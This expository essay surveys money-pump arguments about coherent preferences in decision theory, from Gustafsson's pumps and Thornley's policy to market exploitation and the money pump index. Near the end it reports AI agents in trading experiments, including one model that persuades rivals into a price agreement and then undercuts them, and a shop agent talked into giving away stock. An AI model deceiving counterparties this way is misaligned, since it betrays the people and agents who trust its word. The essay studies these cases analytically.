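To condemn these agents, Gustafsson needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for a result that is arbitrarily likely to be a souring of what one had. He finds this principle compelling but concedes that it may be less plausible than the Principle of Unexploitability. An agent that thinks death infinitely worse than missing a candy bar has little reason to accept it. Gustafsson calls it fanatical to be willing to pay any finite price for a tiny change in risk, but he grants that an infinite difference in value may justify this willingness.

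An agent can be immune to sure-loss pumps without maximising expected utility. Gustafsson describes a rule that compares two lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome, then by their chances of the next worst, and so on until it finds a difference. If the outcomes have a complete and transitive ranking, the rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. Gustafsson, citing 2020 work by Kacper Kowalczyk, says that no pump can lead an agent that follows this rule to a sure loss.

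### Paying to avoid information

Money pumps can also exploit attitudes to unknown probabilities. The trader who judged every trade by its least favourable probability, for example, avoids unknown probabilities. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) presents a pump that works against a wide range of agents with such attitudes, without assuming a particular theory of how they represent their uncertainty.

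Suppose two urns hold red and black balls, and someone draws a ball from each. Half the balls in the first urn are red, but nobody knows the proportion in the second. An agent prefers a $100 ticket on red from the first urn to one on red from the second. She also prefers the first urn for a ticket on black.

Suppose she learns only whether the two balls have the same colour. If they do, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so she has no reason to prefer either. If they do not, red from the second urn pays exactly when black from the first does, so choosing between the red tickets amounts to choosing between red and black from the first urn. If she does not prefer red to black in the first urn, then whichever answer she gets, she will no longer prefer the first urn's red ticket to the second's. If she does prefer red, the same reasoning shows that she will no longer prefer the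 first urn's black ticket to the second's. So she knows in advance that one of her two preferences will disappear or reverse, whatever she learns.

Suppose it is her preference between the red tickets, and that she would give up $2 to have the first one instead of the second. She starts with the first ticket, which carries a $1 charge. Someone offers to let her keep it for another dollar, with no later chance to swap. If she refuses, she will learn whether the balls match, and can then swap her ticket for the second one and owe no charge. By then the first ticket will be no better than the second and will still carry the charge, so she will swap. She therefore pays the extra dollar now to avoid ending up with the second ticket, although she could have kept the first at the original charge by refusing both offers.

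In effect she pays to avoid finding something out. As in the upfront pump, the dealings end when she accepts an offer, so she needs to trust only the later choices she can reach by choosing rationally. The same pump works on an agent who prefers unknown probabilities if the urns are swapped. Elga and Gustafsson give another version for short-sighted agents.

They do assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after she learns anything. They also assume that once she has ruled out a state, its outcomes no longer affect her preferences. This second assumption is plausible, but like Decision-Tree Separability, it requires her to ignore what can no longer happen. An agent who settles on a plan before the draw and keeps to it can refuse both offers.

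### Who is immune?

The Dutch book argument needed a converse theorem showing that coherent credences protect an agent from a sure loss, and Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that their money pump needs a counterpart. The reasoning is fairly simple for a finite series of offers. An expected-utility maximiser with foresight, who conditionalizes and whose utilities stay fixed, ends up with the plan that has the highest expected utility, because the best choice at each point is part of the best plan. Walking away is one of the available plans, and a souring of its result has a lower expected utility, so she never ends up with one.

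An endless series of raises has no last offer from which an agent could reason backwards. Gustafsson argues that the agent still escapes the money pump. If rationality required her to accept every raise, accepting the first would lead to the final penalty, and she would do better to refuse it. So rationality cannot require her to accept them all.

An agent can be immune to money pumps without being coherent. Someone who refuses every trade, for example, is immune whatever he prefers. In 2001 the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement that they called maximal opportunism. They proved that behaviour can meet both standards while satisfying none of the usual consistency conditions. To restore consistency, they had to add two conditions. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that the agent chooses by a complete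 and transitive ranking that obeys the sure-thing principle.

The candidate can avoid a loss despite his inconsistent choices by following a simple rule. He accepts any swap he prefers, except one that would leave him with a soured version of the contract he started with. In the standard pump, he swaps A for C and C for B, then refuses A−. In the upfront pump, he refuses A−, keeps A when the dean offers B, then takes C. His choices between pairs of contracts still run in a circle, but the rule always prevents this loss if he starts with a definite contract and chance plays no part. The rule fails in the random draw, where he refuses to pay $20 beforehand, then pays $40 for a swap, and ends up with the same chances of holding each contract as he could have had for nothing. He would need a broader rule that also covered lotteries.

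Gustafsson would still call this candidate irrational, since he turns down A− for B, even though he prefers A−, because of a contract he can no longer have. But the candidate still has his $20, so the objection cannot be that his preferences have cost him money.

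## Dominated plans: falling short of an available plan

A money pump leaves an agent worse off than if it had refused to trade. An agent can also follow a plan that leaves it worse off than another available plan would have, even when nobody can count on profiting from the mistake.

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes such a case, the Three-Way Money Pump. Suppose the dean lets the job candidate enter one of three rooms and choose a contract there. A minus sign again marks a $20 fee, and the candidate's preferences are still cyclic when he has to pay it.

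| Room | Contracts on offer | He takes | Where he could have had it free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− or B | A− | Room 3 |
| 2 | B− or C | B− | Room 1 |
| 3 | C− or A | C− | Room 2 |

Whichever room he enters, he pays $20 for a contract that he could have got for nothing in another room, so he follows a dominated plan.

But the dean can't count on a profit. The candidate's preferences among the three results, A−, B− and C−, are presumably cyclic too, so nobody can predict which room he will enter. If he arrives with contract A and leaves with A−, the dean has made $20. If he leaves with C−, the dean has made $20 but now employs him at $6,000 a year instead of $5,000. The candidate prefers C− to A, so by his own preferences he is better off than when he arrived. He has wasted $20, but he has not suffered a sure loss compared with making no trade.

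Gustafsson therefore does not rest his case against circular preferences on this example.

### Swapping an apple for an orange and back

Incomplete preferences can also lead to a dominated plan. Suppose the person who can't compare an apple with an orange has an apple (A). Someone offers to swap it for an orange (B). If she accepts, he will offer to swap the orange for an apple with a one-penny charge (A−). She prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

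She has three plans: keep the apple, swap once and keep the orange, or swap twice. Keeping the apple dominates swapping twice, which leaves her with A−. Yet neither swap goes against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer the apple to the orange or the orange to A−.

Her preferences don't require either swap, though, so the pump is not forcing. She can keep the apple, or take the orange and stop. If she stops there, the other party has traded an orange for an apple, which he may not have wanted to do. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, the job candidate had a strict preference at every offer, and those preferences led him to pay.

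If she were indifferent between the two fruits, the penny would lead her to refuse the second swap.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. Wentworth had earlier thought otherwise, giving the example of an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or the reverse. If the person with the apple follows a similar rule and trades only for things she prefers, she keeps her apple and avoids the penny charge. But suppose the second offer would have been to trade the orange for an apple plus a penny (A+). She still refuses the orange, so she ends up with just the apple (A) when she could have had A+.

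This shows that incomplete preferences combined with that trading rule can lead to a dominated plan. The preferences aren't necessarily at fault, though, because she could use another rule.

### Never take less than you turned down

Thornley instead proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. If she swaps her apple for the orange, she has turned down A, so she won't take A−. She ends up with a free apple or a free orange.

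Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump for incomplete preferences and never requires her to act against a preference. Thornley assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, and that she knows in advance what offers she will get and can predict her later choices.

Suppose she can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C, and that if she goes on, the policy requires her to take C although she prefers B to C. The policy can only have ruled out B because she prefers A to B. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C, so both later options are worse than A. Since she could have seen this at the start, she would have taken A and never reached the choice between B and C. Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger trees.

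The proof depends on transitivity, so the policy can't help the job candidate in the same way. In the Upfront Money Pump, he could refuse A−, then refuse B because it is worse than A−. At the last offer, the policy would forbid him to take C, because C is worse than B. He would then have to keep A, even though he prefers C to A.

### The case for ignoring what has gone

The policy's drawback is that it makes choices depend on options the agent can no longer have. Imagine two people with the same preferences, each holding an orange. One gave up a free apple for hers, and the other picked hers from a tree. Someone now offers each of them an apple with a penny charge. The policy forbids the first person to accept but lets the second do as she likes, although they face the same choice.

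This conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters. Gustafsson defends the principle by comparing the lost apple to a sunk cost. By the time she chooses between the orange and A−, the free apple is gone, and she has no preference between the two things she can still get. So he thinks taking A− can't be irrational at that point.

He concludes that the first swap must be the mistake. Swapping twice is irrational as a whole, so if her preferences and credences are not at fault, at least one of the two swaps must be irrational. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does later, so accepting the orange was irrational even if she then keeps it. In general, he thinks she should take what she can have now if continuing might leave her with a soured version of it and can't lead to anything she prefers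 to that soured version.

This caution protects her from the two-offer pump but exposes her to a four-offer pump, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. She starts with the apple, and the offers stop as soon as she accepts one. Her gap in preference between the two fruits remains even when she is charged one or two cents.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Cautious choice |
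|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay one cent to keep the apple | Apple, 1 cent poorer | Apple, 2 cents poorer; or orange | Accept |
| 2. Pay two cents to keep the apple | Apple, 2 cents poorer | Orange | Either |
| 3. Swap the apple for an orange | Orange | Apple; or orange, 1 cent poorer | Accept |
| 4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent | Orange, 1 cent poorer | Apple | Either |

As before, we read the table from the bottom up. At the fourth offer she might choose either fruit. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with an orange and a charge when she could have had the orange free, so she would accept the third offer. At the second offer she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the first offer, then, she might pay two cents for the apple instead of one, and she can't get anything she prefers to the apple at one cent. So she accepts the first offer and pays a cent for an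 apple she could have kept by refusing every offer.

This pump is forcing for a cautious agent who ignores the past, but Thornley's policy stops it. If she has refused a free orange, she won't pay for one, so she would keep the apple at the fourth offer. If she has refused to pay one cent for the apple, she won't pay two. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to a free apple or a free orange, so she has no reason to pay.

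Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to. He grants that this never makes the agent act against its preferences, but he objects that abandoning the plan wouldn't be irrational, so rationality can't require the agent to keep to it. That may be true, but an agent can reliably do something that rationality doesn't require. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated plans just by having this policy and sticking to it.

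The dispute also affects other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the standard version of independence all assume completeness. His arguments against cycles of strict preference and against the reversal of preference described below don't assume it.

### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's proof is informal. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves more general results for any finite tree, including trees with chance events. It calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it, *opportunistic* if no pump that merely permits a loss or a missed gain works on it, and *invulnerable* if it is both.

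Petersen requires only that an agent's preferences contain no circle of weak preferences in which at least one is strict. They may be both incomplete and intransitive. When no chance is involved, this condition is enough to make even a short-sighted agent unexploitable. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's pump with four offers, which depends on the agent looking ahead and expecting that it might choose either of two options separated by a gap in its preferences. A short-sighted agent would refuse to pay a cent for the apple it already has.

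To make the agent opportunistic too, Petersen adds a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable by its preferences at the time. If there are several, it chooses one that was not strictly worse than another available plan at an earlier point. The rule only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to act against a preference. It excludes swapping twice when that leads to A−. It also excludes keeping A when two swaps would lead to A+. Thornley's policy doesn't cover this second case, because at the first offer the agent hasn't yet turned anything down.

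The rule works for an agent that picks a good plan at each step and starts on it, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent uses backward induction, the result holds without that condition. The proofs assume that the agent's credences are exact and its preferences stable.

In the discussion that followed *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that once an agent with incomplete preferences has picked a plan, it will behave as if its preferences were complete. The reply was that no complete ranking predicts the agent's choices from one set of options to the next. Suppose the agent may choose either A+ or B from the set A, A+ and B. If it were indifferent between A+ and B, it would have to choose B+ when offered A+, B and B+, where B+ is slightly better than B. But an agent with incomplete preferences may still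 choose A+.

This reply seems right about what the agent prefers. It is less reassuring to someone who, like the critic, cares only about what the agent does after settling on a plan.

### Changing one's mind halfway

A person whose preferences violate independence can make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway, even though their preferences haven't changed. The best-known examples of such preferences come from a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million in each option has become an 89% chance of nothing.

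Suppose someone with these preferences has an 89% chance of getting nothing and an 11% chance of getting to choose between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million (11% × 10/11), and planning to take the sure sum gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. She prefers the plan to gamble. But suppose that if she gets to choose, she will prefer the sure million, because it will then be the only option with no risk of getting nothing.

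Suppose she starts with a ticket for the gamble. A dealer will offer to swap it for the sure million if she gets that far. Before anything happens, he also offers to cancel the later swap for $1, which would bind her to the gamble. She might respond in three ways.

| Agent | 89% | 10% | 1% | Sure loss? | Dominated plan? | Money pump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores her later change | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | No | No | No |
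| Pays $1 to bind herself | −$1 | $5 million − $1 | −$1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sticks to the gamble | $0 | $5 million | $0 | No | No | No |

The agent who ignores her later change refuses to pay, expecting to gamble, and then takes the sure million if she can. At the start, she liked this plan less than gambling. But it isn't dominated, because it gives her $1 million in the 1% case where the gamble would have paid nothing.

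The dealer can do better against her by starting one step earlier. Suppose she begins with the 11% chance of $1 million and pays him $1 to exchange it for the gamble. If the 11% chance comes up, she pays another $1 to change back. She ends up with what she started with, minus $2 if the 11% chance comes up and minus $1 if it doesn't. This time her trades amount to a sure loss, a dominated plan and a money pump.

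The agent who pays to bind herself does so because she foresees that she will change her mind, and she would rather have the gamble minus $1 than the 11% chance of $1 million. But if she had refused both offers, she would have had the same gamble without paying the $1, so she ends up $1 worse off in every state. Gustafsson uses this pump to argue that rational preferences never reverse in this way.

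Her plan is dominated if refusing both offers was an available plan, as it was on Gustafsson's definition. Others, including the philosopher Lara Buchak, have suggested that a plan should count as available only if the agent can make sure at the start that she will carry it out. On that view, this agent had to choose between the gamble minus $1 and the 11% chance of $1 million, and neither dominates the other. This view would also excuse the job candidate for paying $20 up front, since he too knows that he won't refuse the later offers.

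The agent who sticks to her plan avoids all three costs. But if the 11% chance comes up, she has to turn down a sure million that she now prefers, with a one in eleven chance of ending up with nothing. This makes her easier to criticize than someone who follows Thornley's policy, which only settles choices that preference leaves open. Gustafsson's objections to a resolute job candidate also apply to her. He adds that if she escapes them by changing her preferences to fit the plan, we can imagine cases in which that change costs more than the dealer charges.

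Allais's own two preferences don't imply that she would prefer the sure million to the 10/11 gamble, so someone could have them and escape this tree. *Money-Pump Arguments* has another pump that needs only those two. A coin toss decides which lottery she gets:

- on heads, an 11% chance of $1 million;
- on tails, a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

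After the toss, the dealer will offer to exchange the first lottery for a 10% chance of $5 million, or the second for a sure million, for a $2 fee. She will accept either exchange. Before the toss, however, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. So if the dealer offers not to propose them for $1, she pays him to avoid paying $2 later, though she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

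### Eve and the endless apple

An expected-utility maximiser with foresight can always follow a best plan in a finite tree, but an infinite tree may not have one. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) uses the puzzle of Satan's apple to show what can happen when there is no best plan.

In that puzzle, Eve has to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces of an apple. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much of the apple as possible. Suppose the pieces are a half of the apple, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and that staying is worth 2 to her and the whole apple 1. These utilities are coherent. Taking nothing is then worth 2, taking the first piece is worth 2.5, and taking the first two is worth 2.75. By taking finitely many pieces, she can get as close to 3 as she likes without reaching it, but taking every piece is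 worth only 1.

Every plan that keeps Eve in the Garden is dominated, since she could always have taken one more piece. The only undominated plan is to take the whole apple, because no other plan gives her as much to eat, but that plan gets her expelled. It would be a mistake for her to avoid a dominated plan here, so following one doesn't prove that an agent is incoherent, at least when there are infinitely many plans.

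Eve can also end up with the plan that expels her. Suppose she decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within an hour. She is certain that her choice about each piece won't affect the others. Whatever she does later, she gets more apple by taking this piece, so she takes it, and she reasons the same way about the rest. She might resolve to stop after a million pieces, but unless she can bind herself, she will have just as good a reason to take the next one.

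Arntzenius and colleagues compare Eve to an infinite team of advisers, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others and wants the best for Eve, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Each adviser's advice is good, but following all of it gets her expelled. They conclude that Eve is rational and suffers only because she can't bind herself. If she believed that refusing the first piece would lead her to refuse the others, and that taking it would lead her to take them all, she should refuse it.

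Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. The defence seems to excuse too many people. The agent with Allais's preferences would keep her dollar if she could bind herself for free, and the job candidate would keep his $20. If Eve's inability to bind herself excuses her, it is hard to see why theirs doesn't excuse them. Bartha, Barker and Hájek's *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) argues for the stronger conclusion that if the proposed solutions to such puzzles fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because the agents in these puzzles can be money-pumped without any obvious defect in their preferences.

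Gustafsson replies that coherent agents may miss benefits in infinite cases, but that with foresight they never pay for what they could have kept by walking away. He relies on his argument about the endless series of raises, which he says works even if the agent cannot bind itself or influence its later choices.

The argument works for the raises because refusing one ends the dealings. But Satan can still offer Eve the next piece of apple after she refuses one. If she expects to take all the later pieces, refusing the first only means she is exiled from the Garden with less apple. Gustafsson can still say that nobody has pumped her, since exile with an apple is not simply a soured version of staying in the Garden without one.

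A version with money seems harder for Gustafsson to answer. Suppose someone offers Eve coins worth 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, for a total of $1, but fines her $2 if she takes infinitely many. She values only money, values every dollar equally, and can't influence her later choices. She gains by taking each coin, so she takes them all and ends up $1 poorer than if she had refused them all, although she knew the terms in advance. Gustafsson might say that refusing every coin was never available to her, because she could not have kept to it. But then the job candidate could say the same about refusing all the dean's offers.

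## Exploitation: what an adversary needs in order to profit

The schemes described so far all came with a dean, a bookmaker or a dealer who was ready to run them. Most incoherent agents will never meet such a person. Before anyone can profit from an agent's incoherence, roughly six things have to be true:

- He knows the agent's preferences or prices.
- He has the goods that the agent wants.
- He can make the offers in the right order, and will keep making them.
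- He gains from the series as a whole, which he can't count on if the agent's preferences merely permit each step.
- No rival offers the agent better terms.
- The agent keeps accepting.

Bales points out that people who have none of a rare mineral can't exploit an AI system's circular preferences about it. People who don't know the system's preferences may also pose little risk, though an adversary who got hold of its source code might be able to work them out.

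The adversary also needs to keep making offers. In the Upfront Money Pump, the job candidate pays $20 to keep contract A because he expects the dean to offer him B if he refuses. But B pays $500 a year more than A, so once the candidate has refused to pay, a dean who only wants to save money has no reason to make that offer. A candidate who realises this will keep both A and his $20. So the dean has to be willing to make offers that cost him money, and the candidate has to be sure that he will. Rabinowicz acknowledged in *Money Pump with Foresight* that his own pump works only because the would-be exploiter is persistent, and questioned whether being exploitable is necessarily proof of irrationality.

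An agent can make the same losing series of choices without an exploiter if events happen to present the options in that order. Bales thinks an agent therefore has reason to guard only against the series it is likely to meet. An adversary is more worrying because he can look for any weakness.

Even then, the agent may have better uses for its money. Bales imagines an adversary who asks an AI for £100 and promises in return to bring about an outcome the AI values infinitely. The AI might pay any finite price for a small chance of that outcome. But the adversary may be lying, and the AI could probably find a better way to spend £100 on the same goal.

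### What competition prevents

Suppose you wrongly think eating an apple will save your life, so you would pay $10 million for one. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, points out that this mistake costs you nothing in a competitive market, where you can buy an apple at the ordinary price. But if you think only one farmer's apples will save you, and he knows it, he can charge you $10 million.

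Laibson also gives an example in which a monopolist causes a sure loss. A consumer called Naif has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. She values each day's food at the logarithm of its amount, so extra food matters less when she already has a lot. Each day she gives every later day half the weight of the current one. Today she therefore weighs tomorrow and the day after equally, and she wrongly expects to still weigh them equally when tomorrow comes.

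| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naif's original food | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After one trade with a monopolist | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After two trades with a monopolist | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| After one trade in a competitive market | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After two trades in a competitive market | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On day 1 she wants to even out her food across days 2 and 3, and the monopolist charges the most she will pay for this. On day 2 she cares twice as much about that day as about day 3, so she pays again to undo the change. She ends up with less food on every day than she started with, and the monopolist keeps about a third of a unit.

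If traders compete, they bid this profit away until Naif can trade food between days one for one. She still makes both trades, but she ends up where she began. Every trade at these prices leaves her total at 6 units, so she can't lose food on one day without gaining some on another.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general version of this result. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The theorem covers *time-separable* preferences, which roughly means that the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its separate periods. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) also considered markets with trading costs, where Dutch books become plausible, but only against agents who are wrong about how they will behave later.

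Naif's preferences on any one day break no axiom, but they change overnight and she doesn't foresee the change. If she did, even a monopolist could take nothing from her original 3, 2 and 1. Foresight would therefore protect her, whereas it led the job candidate to pay up front. The theorem doesn't cover his circular preferences, but competition would probably help him too. A second dean could offer him the last swap of the standard pump for $19, and a third for $18, until the fee nearly disappeared.

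But competition doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. If she again trades one for one, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1, which Laibson shows is worse by her preferences on each of the three days. She hasn't suffered a sure loss, though, because she eats more on day 1, and nobody has exploited her, because she still has 6 units in all.

Firms may also compete on the price that customers notice and make their money elsewhere. Laibson gives the example of a $29.99 printer that would use $2,400 of ink over four years at 500 pages a month. An honest rival might not win customers by advertising such costs. In his example of a bank with hidden fees, customers who learn about the fees prefer to stay, because they can keep the cheap basic account and avoid the extras. Customers' random mistakes can also protect profits. If their errors in judging products follow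 a bell curve, going from ten competitors to a million only cuts the mark-up to about a third.

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, found that a market can itself be the means of exploitation. By exploitation they mean that a profit-seeking trader can offer an agent a harmful transaction that the agent will accept, even if the loss isn't certain. Their agents decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by looking at one previous buyer, and they buy if that person did well. Suppose a $1 ticket has a one-in-four chance of paying $3. Buyers lose 25 cents on average, but a quarter of the people who look at a previous buyer will see a winner and buy a ticket.

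Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such agents can lose through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. This is consistent with Laibson and Yariv, because Naif misjudges what she will want later, while these buyers misjudge what they are buying. Charging everyone the same price does little to protect buyers who shouldn't buy at that price.

### Coherent agents lose too

The printer's owner didn't know what the ink would cost, but his preferences and credences may be entirely consistent. Bales argues that people usually take advantage of each other in ways like this. Fraudsters supply false information, investors profit from understanding the stock market better than others do, and governments threaten military action. None of these methods requires the victim to break an axiom, just as the opponent who already knew the weather could win money from a bettor with coherent credences.

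Bales also mentions employers who use their economic power to exploit workers. Whether this fits the earlier definition of exploitation depends on the case. An employer can pay a worker who has no other offers barely enough to make the job worth taking, but she is still slightly better off than if they had never dealt with each other. A threat, however, leaves the victim worse off than if she had never dealt with the person making it.

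AI systems can also deceive one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a simulation in which the testing company Andon Labs had several AI models run competing vending machines. The models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to agree not to sell below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Water sales at the machine run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 lost those sales because it trusted a promise, but an expected-utility maximiser with the same evidence might have trusted it too.

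Bales concludes that an adversary eager to exploit an AI can usually find a method other than a money pump, so satisfying the axioms offers little protection. This seems right for a well-equipped adversary, but coherence still protects the agent from a bookmaker who can exploit only the agent's prices.

### An AI shopkeeper

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

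The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. According to Anthropic, employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, and priced other metal cubes below cost because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. An employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount. Claudius eventually announced it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

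Anthropic later switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, improved the shop's tools and added an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, though the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared. But customers could still fool Claudius. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the manager. Claudius believed this and soon announced that another employee had become the shop's chief executive.

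Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

These losses look much more like persuasion than like money pumps. Customers asked Claudius for things, sometimes with a false story, and it agreed. Nobody led it through a cycle of trades in which it preferred each new position to the last. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent that cares more about pleasing customers than about profit can give away its stock coherently, and it may lose nothing by its own preferences even though the shop's owner does.

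Claudius's reversal over discount codes is the best candidate for an inconsistency. But a shopkeeper could drop a policy and revive it under pressure without having circular preferences, and the customers who benefited were simply getting cheaper goods. Missing information more easily explains why Claudius sold the cubes below cost, a mistake it could have avoided by checking the price.

Missing information also mattered in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its employee's ranking on 61% of pairs. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what the employees liked.

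### How much could someone take?

In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the *money pump index*, which measures a shopper's inconsistency in monetary terms using only a record of prices and purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with two baskets of goods.

| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | She buys | Extra cost of her choice |
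|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $11 | $8 | Basket 1 | $3 |
| Second week | $7 | $9 | Basket 2 | $2 |

Each week she pays extra for the basket she chooses, so her purchases suggest that she prefers each basket to the other. An arbitrageur who already has a basket 1 could sell it to her for $11 in the first week and replace it for $7 in the second. He could also buy a basket 2 for $8 in the first week and sell it to her for $9 in the second. He would make $5 on her total spending of $20, an index of 25%.

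In general, take a cycle of *m* purchases in which the shopper could have afforded the next basket each time, and at least once for less than she spent. Let *p*ₖ be the list of prices at purchase *k* and *x*ₖ the basket she bought. Then

MPI = Σₖ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σₖ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ,

where the basket after the last one is the first. The top line adds up the extra amounts she paid, and the bottom line is what she spent.

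One shopper can have many cycles. When Kader adds a third purchase to the example, two more cycles appear, with indices of 12.5% and 20%, and the average of the three is about 19%. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Finding the exact average is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. Kader therefore samples sets of cycles from which all the others can be built.

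Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to scanner data on household shopping and averaged it only over cycles of up to four purchases. In the same data, Kader found 396 households whose choices contained at least one violation. Kader's estimates took seconds to compute and closely matched the original averages, so ignoring longer cycles had made little difference.

The index doesn't show that anyone lost this money to an arbitrageur. He would need to know in the first week what the shopper would buy in the second, and to have no rival who could undercut him. Without an arbitrageur, the 25% is what she would have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite weeks, for $8 and $7 instead of $11 and $9. That makes it closer to the cost of a dominated plan, but only if her tastes stayed the same. If she had guests in the first week, she may have had a good reason to pay more for basket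 1. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the amount that someone could pump from a consumer as a useful measure of how far she departs from maximising a stable utility function, whether or not anyone tries to pump it.

### Would a money pump work on a language model?

Language models now make some economic choices for people, and a counterparty could drain money from the owner of a model with circular preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models publicly available in June 2026. They showed each model a menu of assets, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%. The model chose by producing a single token, a small unit of text. For models with public weights, they read the internal scores behind the choice. For the others, they asked the same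 question many times and counted the answers.

The models did perfectly or almost perfectly on three of the six tests. They preferred an asset with a higher return and lower risk. When an asset gradually improved from worse than a reference asset to better, they switched their preference to it as they should. And if a model preferred one asset to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third, which leaves an adversary little opportunity to profit from circular trades.

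They did worst on two tests of presentation. One offered the same asset under two labels, A and B, and scored the model by

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

where P(A) is the probability of answering A. A model that chose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would score 0.8, although the options were identical. The other test added a third asset that was worse than both of the originals. This should leave the odds between the first two unchanged. If it moved them from even to two to one, the score would be 2/(1 + 2), or about 0.67.

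A counterparty who writes the menu might therefore be able to move a model back and forth between two assets by reordering them or adding a decoy. But Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable, and that order and decoys changed choices only when a model was close to indifferent. So the counterparty probably couldn't charge much for each swap.

The sixth test, which they call completeness, only checks that the model answers with a label from the menu. It can't detect a preferential gap, because the model has to choose something. The one-token format also leaves a model no room to reason, so an agent that deliberates before trading might do better or worse. Nobody took any money in these tests, just as nobody collected the guaranteed profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated from models' forecasts.

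### Adversaries who can't find every weakness

A bookmaker has to find a Dutch book before he can use it. Finding one is easy with two rain tickets, but thirty unrelated yes-or-no claims can be true or false in more than a billion combinations. Testing whether a set of credences is coherent is *NP-complete* in general. Anyone given a suitable proof of coherence can check it quickly, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case.

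Checking whether credences are coherent can be hard. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1 in each of a long list of conditions. Her credences are coherent if and only if all the conditions can be true at once, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem. This can keep her from knowing whether she is coherent and keep a bookmaker from finding where she isn't.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) classifies traders by how many claims they can combine in one set of bets. For any fixed limit on that number, checking whether a trader can guarantee a profit takes only polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the total number of claims.

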